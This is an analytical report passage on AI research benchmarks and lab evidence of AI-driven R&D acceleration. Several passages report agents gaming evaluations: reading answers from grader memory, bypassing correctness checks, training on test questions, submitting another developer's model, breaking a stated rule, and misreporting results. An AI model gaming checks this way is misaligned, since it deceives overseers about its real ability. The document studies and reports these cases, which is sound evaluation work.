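These ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, which it describes as quite subjective. They also measure something different from benchmark scores. An AI could get full marks on a test of writing experiment code, but the rating would still be 3 if a company's researchers directed that work closely.

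The table below places the FRE task against some of the work Epoch AI describes. The mapping is the author's own, not Epoch AI's.

| Work in AI research and development | Does the FRE task cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for experiments | Yes | 306 of the 437 items grade the code |
| Carrying out training runs | Partly | The agent trains models, but only on one GPU |
| Deciding which experiment to run next | Barely | The paper's authors chose the experiments, so the agent can only choose their order and what to skip |
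| Watching live runs and catching problems | Barely | The agent can watch its own short jobs, but the judge sees only the finished files and logs |
| Restoring a failed run | Barely | The agent can restart a crashed script, but earns nothing for doing so |
| Deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe | No | No larger run follows |
| Keeping a large cluster healthy and busy | No | The testers supply a working machine |
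| Keeping the service for customers running | No | There are no customers |

The FRE task leaves out, among other things, the hardware failures and loss spikes that took so much effort in Meta's and the K2 Team's large runs. Someone could do very well on the task without having faced either problem.

But counting rows would exaggerate the gap, because Epoch AI's list doesn't weight tasks by the hours they take. Researchers in the 2024 interviews said coding and debugging took far more time than choosing ideas, so the work in the first row may take more time than the work in several other rows combined.

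RECLAIM covers slightly more of the list. Its agents request GPUs from a shared cluster and choose how many to use and for how long, but people keep the cluster running.

### The argument from history

Some of these gaps may exist because the field has changed. In 2017 a single paper could contain most of an important advance. The main models in the Transformer paper were trained on one machine with eight GPUs, so anyone who reproduced the paper was doing something close to a leading laboratory's work. Since then, laboratories have put more of their effort into data, infrastructure and post-training, and have published less about how they do this work. Benchmark builders can use only what is public, so their tasks still resemble the earlier work, and a high score is weak evidence that an AI could do the current work.

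PaperBench's selection rules are good evidence for this argument. Starace and colleagues excluded papers that needed training across several machines, which rules out anything like the Llama 3 or Beam runs. They excluded papers that needed people to collect or label data, so an agent never has to organise anything like Meta's human ranking of answers. They also excluded papers that depended on closed models, papers that mainly presented new software, and papers where at least three quarters of the authors had affiliations that made collaboration unlikely, such as commercial laboratories.

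Each rule makes sense for a test that outsiders must be able to afford and grade, but together the rules remove most of what sets a frontier laboratory apart from a university group.

The historical part of the argument is weaker. Papers in 2017 may have left out just as much engineering work, and PaperBench's subjects aren't old. They include shrinking language models, the effect of preference training on toxic output, and what models forget during fine-tuning. Most conference papers in 2024 came from people without a frontier laboratory's resources, as was probably also true in 2017. So these tasks may be better described as academic than out of date, though either way they don't match current frontier work.

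### Papers supply checkable answers

Defenders of benchmarks based on papers can reply that a test needs a right answer, which a paper provides, while work inside a laboratory often has no answer that an outsider could check. 量子位 argues that testers can grade replications in PaperBenchX accurately because the answers are known. A paper's authors can also help write the marking scheme, as one of FRE's authors did.

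Published answers are less dependable than this suggests. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one long replication effort that reproduced only 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code. An agent may therefore fail because the paper is wrong or leaves out a necessary detail. RECLAIM's builders found the compute requirement in the paper for only 20 of their 100 tasks and had to estimate it for the other 80.

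A number that matches the paper's doesn't prove that the agent did the work properly. 量子位 warns that it could come from the wrong physical model, an unfinished simulation, or data processing that happens to give a plausible value. RECLAIM's auditor traces each number back to the run that produced it, and its verdicts on which runs had succeeded agreed fairly well with those of human graders. This makes RECLAIM's low scores more informative than the high scores on PaperBench Code-Dev, which never checks results.

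Checkable tasks can also be built from things laboratories measure, such as training speed, loss and scores on held-out questions. RE-Bench and PostTrainBench use goals of this kind. Checkable answers are a good reason to build some tests from papers, but they don't make those tests representative of frontier work.

### How far the skills carry over

Another reply is that implementing a method, debugging it and running experiments take much the same skills in any project. An engineer who fixes a data loader for a small replication could probably fix one for a large training run. Most of Owen's participants predicted that an AI able to solve the existing engineering benchmarks would significantly accelerate AI research and development.

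Hughes (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, writes that papers leave out details, so a replicator has to form and test hypotheses about what the authors did, much as in open-ended research. Hughes used replication tasks to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent. It outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on tasks held back from its training.

Some evidence also suggests that agents help people with real replications. In a small randomised experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, people reproduced results from 20 machine learning and social science papers about twice as fast with an agent. The true speedup was probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit before the person finished.

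These results support the reply for small experiments, but even within one benchmark a model can be good at one skill and poor at another. In PaperBench, o1 earned 43% of the marks for writing code and under 5% for getting it to run. o1 was an early reasoning model, and the gap may well be smaller for newer ones. Code-Dev scores can't show whether it is, because they leave out execution.

RECLAIM's agents had trouble sticking with a task, and their failed attempts used an average of 29% of their compute budget. On the papers with the largest budgets, the agents used only about 6% of their chip time and succeeded in one of 48 attempts. Their most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. On a large run, that mistake could waste weeks of computing.

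AI agents also struggle to judge their own work. The agents Nadgir and colleagues tested solved 93% of tasks on average but reported average confidence of only 32%, and their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. This weakness would matter much more in new research, where someone has to decide which results to trust, than on a benchmark with known answers.

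Hughes tested Faraday on more replication tasks, so the results show that its skills extend to new papers but not whether they extend to other kinds of work. As developers train models on tasks like these, scores could also rise faster than the general ability the benchmarks are supposed to measure.

### Data ablations have the same form

The strongest reply is that an agent that can replicate a data ablation from a paper can do part of the work that has improved models most. Patel and Han attributed more of the gain to data than to model recipes, in an experiment that used small models, fixed compute budgets and benchmark scores. Laboratories routinely run similar tests, as the Olmo team did to choose its web mixture and mathematics sources.

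But existing benchmarks contain little of this work. Only one of PaperBench's 20 papers falls under the conference topic of data-centric AI. That paper is about choosing a small set of training examples that preserves a model's performance, which is quite different from deciding how to filter billions of web pages.

The agent also gets the research question from the paper. The Olmo team, by contrast, had to find candidate sources before it could compare them. The ablation may be the easiest part of the job to automate, since someone has already decided what to vary and what to measure.

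The best data for a small training run can be the wrong data for a large one, as Mohri and colleagues found with filtering, so an agent could replicate a small experiment perfectly and still give bad advice about a larger run. Human researchers face the same risk, which is why Reflection's staff tested changes at several sizes. A benchmark with one model size and one target number doesn't test whether an agent can judge which results will hold at other sizes.

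Newer tasks can remove some of these limits. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Its builders delete the code for a paper's main contribution and give an agent five hours, without internet access, to write something that works better than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of 48 computer science papers. To beat the original, an agent has to search for improvements, which is closer to what a data team does than matching a known number, although the goal and the measure are still fixed in advance.

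A similar test could remove the filter from a published dataset, ask the agent to build a better one, and score it by training models of several sizes on the filtered data. The result could be checked like a paper's, and the test would cover more of what laboratories do. But the agent would start from web pages that other people had collected.

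## Benchmarks built on training runs, data and post-training

Some benchmarks already test agents on the work of producing models. In these pipeline benchmarks, an agent speeds up a training run, chooses training data or post-trains a base model. It gets a starting point, a budget and a metric to improve, usually with no published result to match.

### RE-Bench and KernelBench

RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues at METR released in 2024, is one of the oldest of these benchmarks. It has seven tasks, including making a GPU program faster and using small runs to predict the best settings for a larger one, and it allows up to six H100 chips. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were slightly ahead at eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours spread over several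 attempts.

Those agents ran on 2024 models, but METR still thought that agents in 2026 generally did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its RE-Bench runs. In one run, it found the correct answer in the grader's memory and returned that instead of computing it.

Ouyang and colleagues at Stanford released KernelBench in 2025. A kernel is a small program that carries out an operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices. The benchmark has 250 pieces of code written in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and a model has to write kernels that produce the same output faster. Models are compared with PyTorch itself, which engineers have tuned for years, rather than with human participants.

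KernelBench's score, fast_p, is the share of tasks on which the new kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as the baseline. If a model writes 100 kernels, 60 are correct, and 15 of those are more than twice as fast, then fast_2 is 15%. The first models tested, now several generations old, matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than a fifth of tasks.

Large speedups on such tests deserve suspicion. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent that wrote extremely fast kernels, then acknowledged that the agent had found a flaw in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

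### One attempt at PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a whole stage of model development, post-training, rather than on a single kernel. An agent gets a base model, one test to improve it on, one H100 GPU and ten hours. It has internet access but gets no starter code, training data or settings. It can use almost any data and any training method, but it can't train on the test questions, alter the grading software or submit a different model. A full evaluation covers all 28 pairings of four base models, which have 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with seven tests.

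In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The agent wrote a task list, checked the clock and the GPU, and tried 20 problems on the base model, which solved none of them.

The agent then searched the web for a public set of coding exercises and wrote a training script. The script used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. To keep test questions out of the training data, it also removed any example containing one of more than 70 HumanEval function names.

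The agent planned two passes through 203,178 examples for its first training run. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, the run was 38% complete and needed another nine hours. It then hit a time limit and stopped. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and a single pass, and doubled the batch size. This run finished, but the evaluation software couldn't load the trained model. The agent worked out that Gemma 3 also accepts images and that the software needed a settings file for them. After the agent downloaded the file, the model solved 28.7% of 150 problems.

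A final run, with two passes through 30,000 examples, raised the score to 37.3%, and the agent submitted that model. The attempt took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in Opus fees. More than half the time was spent on a run that produced nothing, and some of the rest on dealing with a missing file. This is much like the debugging that Owen's interviewees described.

The developers' own post-trained versions of the four base models average 71.5% on HumanEval, nearly twice the agent's score. Some of the agent's gain probably came from better formatting, since base models often give a sensible answer in a form that the grader rejects. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the four base models averaged 31.5% without any training.

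### Agents against the developers' own models

Across all 28 pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent in March 2026, with 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% and the developers' versions 51.1%. These are weighted averages, in which the weight of each test is proportional to:

1 / (developers' score − base models' score)

The developers' post-training adds 83.5 points on BFCL, which tests whether models call software functions correctly, but only 27.7 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. One point on GPQA therefore counts about three times as much as one on BFCL.

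The few worked examples alone raised the base models' overall score to 18.1%, closing two thirds of the gap to Opus 4.6's score. Rank and colleagues therefore expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Going further would probably take reinforcement learning, learning from stronger models, or new methods.

Agents have since passed that mark on at least one base model. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results from November for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, whose base version scores 4.5%.

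| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Alibaba's own version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 15.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 30.5 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
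| Weighted average | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about four fifths of the gap in scores between the base model and Alibaba's version. But its scores come from seven models, each trained for one test, while Alibaba's come from a single model that has to handle every task. Training for BFCL alone might well make a model worse at conversation, and the benchmark wouldn't measure that. Developers, however, have the advantage of spending thousands of GPU-hours on post-training, while the agents had ten.

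In the March results, all the agents relied mainly on fine-tuning with examples. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of its tasks. The agents spent most of their effort revising data and settings, so PostTrainBench is partly a test of data curation. The results give little evidence about whether an agent could run reinforcement learning on the scale of Beam's.

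Rank and colleagues also used a language model to look for cheating. It raised 23 flags across five of the more recent agents, 12 of them in 84 runs of Opus 4.6, the top scorer. In one case, Opus copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions. MiniMax M2.5 trained its model on all 448 GPQA questions, repeated ten times. Kimi K2.5 abandoned fine-tuning and submitted Alibaba's finished model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it was not allowed to generate data with OpenAI's models, but did so about four and a half hours later.

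Flagged runs get the base model's score, so cheating lowers an agent's average when the judge catches it. The judge can also miss cases, which is a reason for some care with the most impressive result from March. In that result, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's version. The same agent had repeatedly trained on BFCL's test data in other runs, apparently because the file was labelled "train".

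More compute doesn't help much when the task is to invent a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, 300 times PostTrainBench's allowance. Each model had to invent a post-training technique as good as one from a recent paper it had never seen. Sol achieved 35% of the paper's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for slower training and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5 achieved no real gain, though it reran nearly identical experiments "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

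Newer models that seemed to have memorised the paper also fell short of its results, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle. However, InnovationEval uses only one paper as its target, so its findings may reflect that paper's method as much as the abilities of agents in general.

### Two years of the NanoGPT speedrun

Most of these tests have limited human baselines, but the NanoGPT speedrun has a much better one because people have competed at it in public since May 2024. Competitors use eight H100s to train a small language model, originally GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public set of web pages. The fastest run wins. The record had fallen from 45 minutes to about 86 seconds by March 2026.

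*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns this history into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent gets the code of one record and has to reproduce the improvement that people found next, with or without hints. According to Rank and colleagues, the best agents recovered only 46% of the human speedup even with hints. Reproducing a known improvement is close to what paper-based benchmarks test, but an agent can also start from the latest record and look for something new.

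In April 2026 METR, with help from Claude Code, classified the first 77 speedrun records by how hard each idea was to find and where it came from. Ideas imported from papers or software libraries gave a combined speedup of 6.7-fold, adapted ideas 3.0-fold and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6-fold. The product of these roughly matches the overall 31-fold gain. METR attributes about 21-fold to the easier ideas, which it rates as shallow or moderate, leaving about 1.5-fold for deeper ones. One shallow change, switching to a newly released PyTorch tool for attention, made training 30% faster.

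Contributors to the speedrun mostly changed the architecture at first, then attention and how work is divided between chips. More recent gains have come from optimizers and kernels. This looks a little like the wider history, but a shift to data couldn't appear in the speedrun because all contributors train on FineWeb.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a person. *Aster* (2026) reports gains of 1.3% for Hiverge, 0.9% for Locus and 1.6% for Aster itself, which cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds. The fourth agent, Station, changed the learning-rate and sequence-length schedules and found that the compiled code had been ignoring one setting, which people had missed for months. METR rates all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but recent human records look much the same, so four examples can't show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

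METR gives four reasons not to read too much into the speedrun. The agents' training data may have contained the relevant ideas. The public record includes only successful attempts, so outsiders don't know how many failures or how much compute it took to produce them. The changes that improve a 124-million-parameter model may differ from those that improve a frontier model. Pretraining is also only one part of AI research, so it is unclear how much the whole field would speed up if pretraining progressed faster.

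Good evidence supports the first caution. When METR gave Claude Opus 4.7 a record from November 2024 as its starting point, the agent wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one. Developers can also train agents on the speedrun itself, as *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes. This training would make an agent look better at research than it is, and OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they do it.

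### What an agent's budget buys

In later work on the speedrun, METR measures agents' ability by their expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human for the same money only when the budget is below that horizon.

METR needs two curves to find the horizon. For the human curve, it interviewed two leading contributors, who estimated that six of their records together took 142 hours and saved 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. A language model examined the code behind every record and estimated 10 hours for each 1%. It had underestimated the six known cases, so METR multiplied its figure by 1.58 to get about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 for each 1%, which METR rounds to $2,500.

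METR tested six models as agents, starting from the March 2026 training-time record of 85.56 seconds, with up to $10,000 each and 32 H100s for experiments. At the human rate of $2,500 per 1% speedup, a person with $3,300 would make training about 1.3% faster. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the same gain with that amount but fell behind the human rate beyond it. With $10,000, it finished at about 1.5%, while a person would be expected to gain 4%. GPT-5.5 fell behind the human rate after $2,300, and GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

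The answer depends heavily on the cost of human work. If people need only $1,000 for a 1% gain, Opus 4.8's horizon shrinks to $120, slightly below GPT-5.5's $160. At $10,000 per 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon grows to $14,400. That is more than the agents' budget, so the figure is presumably based on the assumption that the curve had gone flat.

METR's average of 24 hours of human work per record is probably too low. One contributor also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about speedrun ideas, which adds 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records. The comparison also counts the cost of agents' experiments, which made up 70 to 90% of most agents' bills, but leaves out what people spent on computing, since each contributor had paid only $3,000 to $4,000 across all their records. Both points suggest that the true horizons are longer.

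The quality of the agents' changes suggests the opposite. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes that produced about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. They liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the agent found by studying its training logs, but much of the rest was "mostly fiddling with knobs". One rejected change froze part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, which has little use beyond reaching that specific target.

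Agents also tried to cheat on early versions of the task, so METR now uses a protected program to time the run, calculate the loss and check that the model starts untrained.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are no longer the strongest models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe rapid improvement in capabilities, so a horizon measured a few months ago is probably out of date. If agents' returns no longer diminish faster than people's, the two curves may not cross, in which case the measure will no longer work.

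### Muon and the question of transfer

A 1.5% saving on an 86-second run matters only if the same idea, or the same skill at finding ideas, also works on large models.

The best evidence that ideas can transfer is the Muon optimizer, which appeared in the speedrun's third record. For each matrix of parameters, Muon keeps a running average of recent gradients, which show how to change the parameters to lower the loss. Any such average can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold directions and Σ holds their strengths. Muon replaces it with roughly UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. If the strengths were 10 and 0.1, an ordinary update would move the matrix 100 times as far in one direction as in the other, while Muon would move it about equally far in both. Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly.

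Moonshot used Muon to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, some 8,000 times as many as the speedrun's GPT-2. Zhipu used it for GLM-4.5. Muon's core idea came from a small test, but making it safe at scale took further work on large models. Moonshot's engineers added weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and for K2 they also added a step that limits attention scores when they risk growing out of control.

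Muon is also the only invention from the speedrun's 77 records that METR names as having reached large models. How much it saves there is uncertain. METR treats Muon as an example of an improvement that gains value with scale, but in Ma's comparison the advantage of the fastest optimizers, including Muon, shrank as models grew. Muon's popularity doesn't show that the savings are large, because even a small speedup would be worth having. Being 1.1 times as fast would save about $9 million on a $100 million training run.

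Small tests can also miss improvements. A speedrun entry uses at most about 7 × 10^17 FLOP, which is what eight H100s could do in 86 seconds at their full 16-bit speed. Chinchilla's correction to the scaling laws saved little compute even in runs a hundred times larger, and Allen-Zhu's Canon layers also needed far bigger runs to show a benefit. A small test might give an agent no credit for proposing either change, even though it would reward a kernel change that saved one second.

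A laboratory finds out that a change fails at scale when it tries the next size up, but if a change looks worthless in a small test, nobody tries it again, even if it would have worked at scale. The speedrun therefore seems to be a better test of an agent's ability to find efficiency tricks than of its ability to find the changes that have mattered most since 2017. A second track uses a 350-million-parameter model, but this is less than three times as large as the model in the first track, so it can't reveal much about scale.

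The evidence for small tests is more favorable on a separate question, whether the skills they measure transfer to larger training runs. Finding a bottleneck in a training log, as GPT-5.5 did, is useful in a run of any size.

### Tests of data and infrastructure work

Newer benchmarks cover two kinds of work that the speedrun leaves out or barely touches. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) introduces Curation-Bench, in which an agent chooses training data from a fixed collection. In one task, the agent picks 10,000 examples from 665,000 to fine-tune a model that handles images and text. Over ten rounds, it sees the model's scores on eight tests and revises its selection.

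All the agents did significantly better than random selection. In a second task, Claude Code also beat the best existing filter when it chose data for a small image model trained from scratch. These results show that agents can do useful curation, but they don't show whether agents match experts, because no human data team took part. The paper calls the agents "useful executors, narrow researchers". Its tasks resemble the Olmo team's work after the researchers had found and extracted their sources.

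An agent that chooses data for one test can also produce a model that is good at nothing else. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) is designed to prevent this by requiring agents to improve a model in several domains at once, with data that isn't limited to a fixed pool. It then uses separate tests to check whether the improvement is general. This is closer to the problem laboratories face, because they need to improve a model's mathematics without damaging its writing.

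The University of Science and Technology of China and the Chinese laboratory StepFun built *Φ-Bench* (2026) to test infrastructure work. Its 85 tasks come from real software for training and running language models. Some require the agent to write one missing kernel function, while others require it to complete a long piece of development or to speed up a whole system, where it has to decide what to change. In September 2026 the best of eight models, Claude Opus 5, scored 36.53%.

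Every model did worse on long tasks that involved a whole repository than on kernels. Kernel tests are therefore a poor guide to infrastructure work in general, since an agent could score high on KernelBench and still struggle to work in a large codebase. The stronger models on Φ-Bench experimented more carefully, testing ideas in local runs that needed little compute and ruling out other explanations before they drew conclusions.

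### Work that has no score

Even a repository-wide task is simpler than the same work in a company. The agent works on its own copy of the code, which nobody else changes, and in METR's speedrun task it edits a single file. At a frontier laboratory, hundreds of people may depend on the same training software, so an engineer has to consider whose experiments a change will break and whether a 1% gain justifies code that colleagues will find hard to maintain. The speedrun's maintainer makes a similar judgement on a smaller scale when reviewing changes, and this review removed close to half of the agents' measured progress.

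Hardware failure is almost absent from these tests because they use few GPUs for short periods. At the rate of unplanned interruptions in the Llama 3 run, a single GPU would cause one about every 2,100 days. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a ten-hour PostTrainBench attempt on one GPU would be interrupted about once in every 5,000 attempts. METR's runs, which use 32 GPUs for five days, would be interrupted about once in every 13.

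A benchmark could simulate such faults cheaply, by giving an agent the logs of a real failure or breaking a small cluster on purpose, but it would leave out the pressure of deciding what to do while thousands of expensive chips sit idle. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) surveys research that already applies language models to scheduling GPU clusters and tracing the causes of faults.

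Buying data is harder to reproduce in a benchmark. Agents in PostTrainBench look for free datasets online, and Curation-Bench supplies the data. Neither benchmark requires agents to estimate what a publisher's archive is worth, agree a licence, or hire and check specialists who write training problems. A laboratory learns whether such a purchase was worthwhile only after it pays for the data and trains on it, and even then other changes to the model may hide the effect.

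The same difficulty affects many of the sixty-odd tasks on Epoch AI's list. METR acknowledges that its measure suits only problems with a well-defined goal, and that much of AI research can't easily be put in that form. For example, a team deciding whether to delay a release for another month of reinforcement learning, or which of two promising projects gets the chips, can't run the alternative to see whether it chose correctly.

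Expert judgement can partly replace a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test in which agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished research papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' human authors rejected both results. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing, kept pursuing dead ends and drifted from their instructions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* contrasts this with the narrow, checkable tasks on which agents have recently done well. The evidence is limited, because the test covered only two projects and the judges had their own answers to the same questions. But InnovationEval found a similar combination of good engineering and poor research decisions. Its agents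 had plenty of computing time and ran many experiments, but misjudged or misreported the results.

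## How benchmark scores compare with AI's share of work inside laboratories

If a benchmark measures the ability to do AI research, its scores should rise as AI does more of the research at laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about their own work for a rough comparison, though most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic.

### Tests made from internal work

Both companies release a system card, a document on abilities and risks, with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two evaluations built from the company's own work. In the first, the model gets OpenAI's code as it stood before an employee changed it and has to make an equivalent change, which hidden tests check. The second has 20 research and engineering bottlenecks that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5 completed under half of the code changes and solved hardly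 any of the bottlenecks.

The code changes come from a frontier laboratory, but they closely resemble tasks from a paper because somebody had already decided what to change. The bottlenecks are more like the K2 Team's loss spikes, where the hard part was finding out what had gone wrong.

Other internal tests stopped distinguishing between models. OpenAI once tested models on its interview questions for research engineers, and by early 2025 they could answer nearly all of them. Anthropic's tests included speeding up GPU kernels and the code that trains a small language model, much like KernelBench and the NanoGPT speedrun. By the start of 2026, the company considered all its AI research tests close to saturated. Agents also saturated a public benchmark on reproducing papers, probably CORE-Bench, within fifteen months, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

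Anthropic then gave more weight to other evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company's February 2026 risk report relied on internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, as well as its research tests. Anthropic also tested Claude's research decisions by taking difficult moments from real research sessions and asking it to choose the next step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This test is closer to a researcher's daily work than copying a known result is, but matching the human's choice doesn't show that the choice was right.

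Epoch AI tried something similar with its own staff's work in November 2026. According to its *Our latest work*, none of six models met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index.

### What staff say

Surveys of researchers are easy to run and cover work that no test reproduces, but people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

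Anthropic's February 2026 report used a staff survey to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. METR reviewed the report in May 2026 and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and it objected to how the questions were framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

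METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. But it pointed out a gap in the argument. AI could speed up research a great deal before it can replace a researcher, so a survey about replacement could miss most of the effect.

Surveys about speed have the opposite problem, because their answers seem too high. Staff at Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Taken strictly, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that claim means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up for technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, meetings included. Redwood considered this very unlikely. By October 2026 some estimates in informal Slack polls had reached 12-fold, according to EconoTimes'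 *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR gave those polls limited weight because staff had answered them without much thought.

### Anthropic's estimate of 26%

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The measure doesn't depend on staff estimates of their own productivity.

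Anthropic's own models produced the ratings on the 0-to-5 automation scale from Epoch AI's task list. "Led" presumably means a rating near 4, where AI completes most of a task and a person supervises.

So the measure is much stricter than a count of code output. The Next Web's headline figure of 80% of code is three times as large, although the two figures are for different months. An engineer who plans a change, has Claude write it and then corrects it adds to Claude's share of the code but not necessarily to the share of work Claude leads.

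Which work makes up the 26% matters a lot for judging benchmarks. *When AI builds itself* divides the building of a frontier model into engineering and research. If, for example, engineering is 60% of the work, and Claude leads 40% of the engineering but only 5% of the research, the total is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 5%, or 26%. Leading 26% of both kinds would give the same total. The uneven shares would fit benchmarks on which agents write good code but make poor research decisions, while equal shares would mean those benchmarks had missed something important.

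Another weakness is that the model rates its own contribution, and overrating it would make the figures too high. This might distort the trend less, provided the same model rated both months by the same rules. A consistent bias would have to be huge to produce a rise from under 1% to 26%, so the direction of the change is much more believable than its exact size.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

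METR's assessment is the most thorough outside check. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

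The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch's software, using about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses gave an acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR settled on roughly a doubling, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

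The estimated acceleration can depend heavily on the choice of breakpoint. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's estimates from April, when Mythos Preview was the newest model. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. With the break at Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos, growth rose 4.28-fold, because a single strong model largely determined the new slope.

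Unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could fit a one-time step at Mythos, but that the internal models make that explanation untenable. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Including the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old slope also fits well.

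The public can't check METR's reasoning any further because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

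Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models of July 15 had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

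Using the figure of 1.9 to validate benchmarks is a problem because AECI is itself made of benchmarks. The figure shows that scores on well-specified tasks rose faster, but METR says the connection to wider real-world ability is uncertain. The interviews and internal research data would be a more independent check, but they make up most of what Anthropic redacted.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

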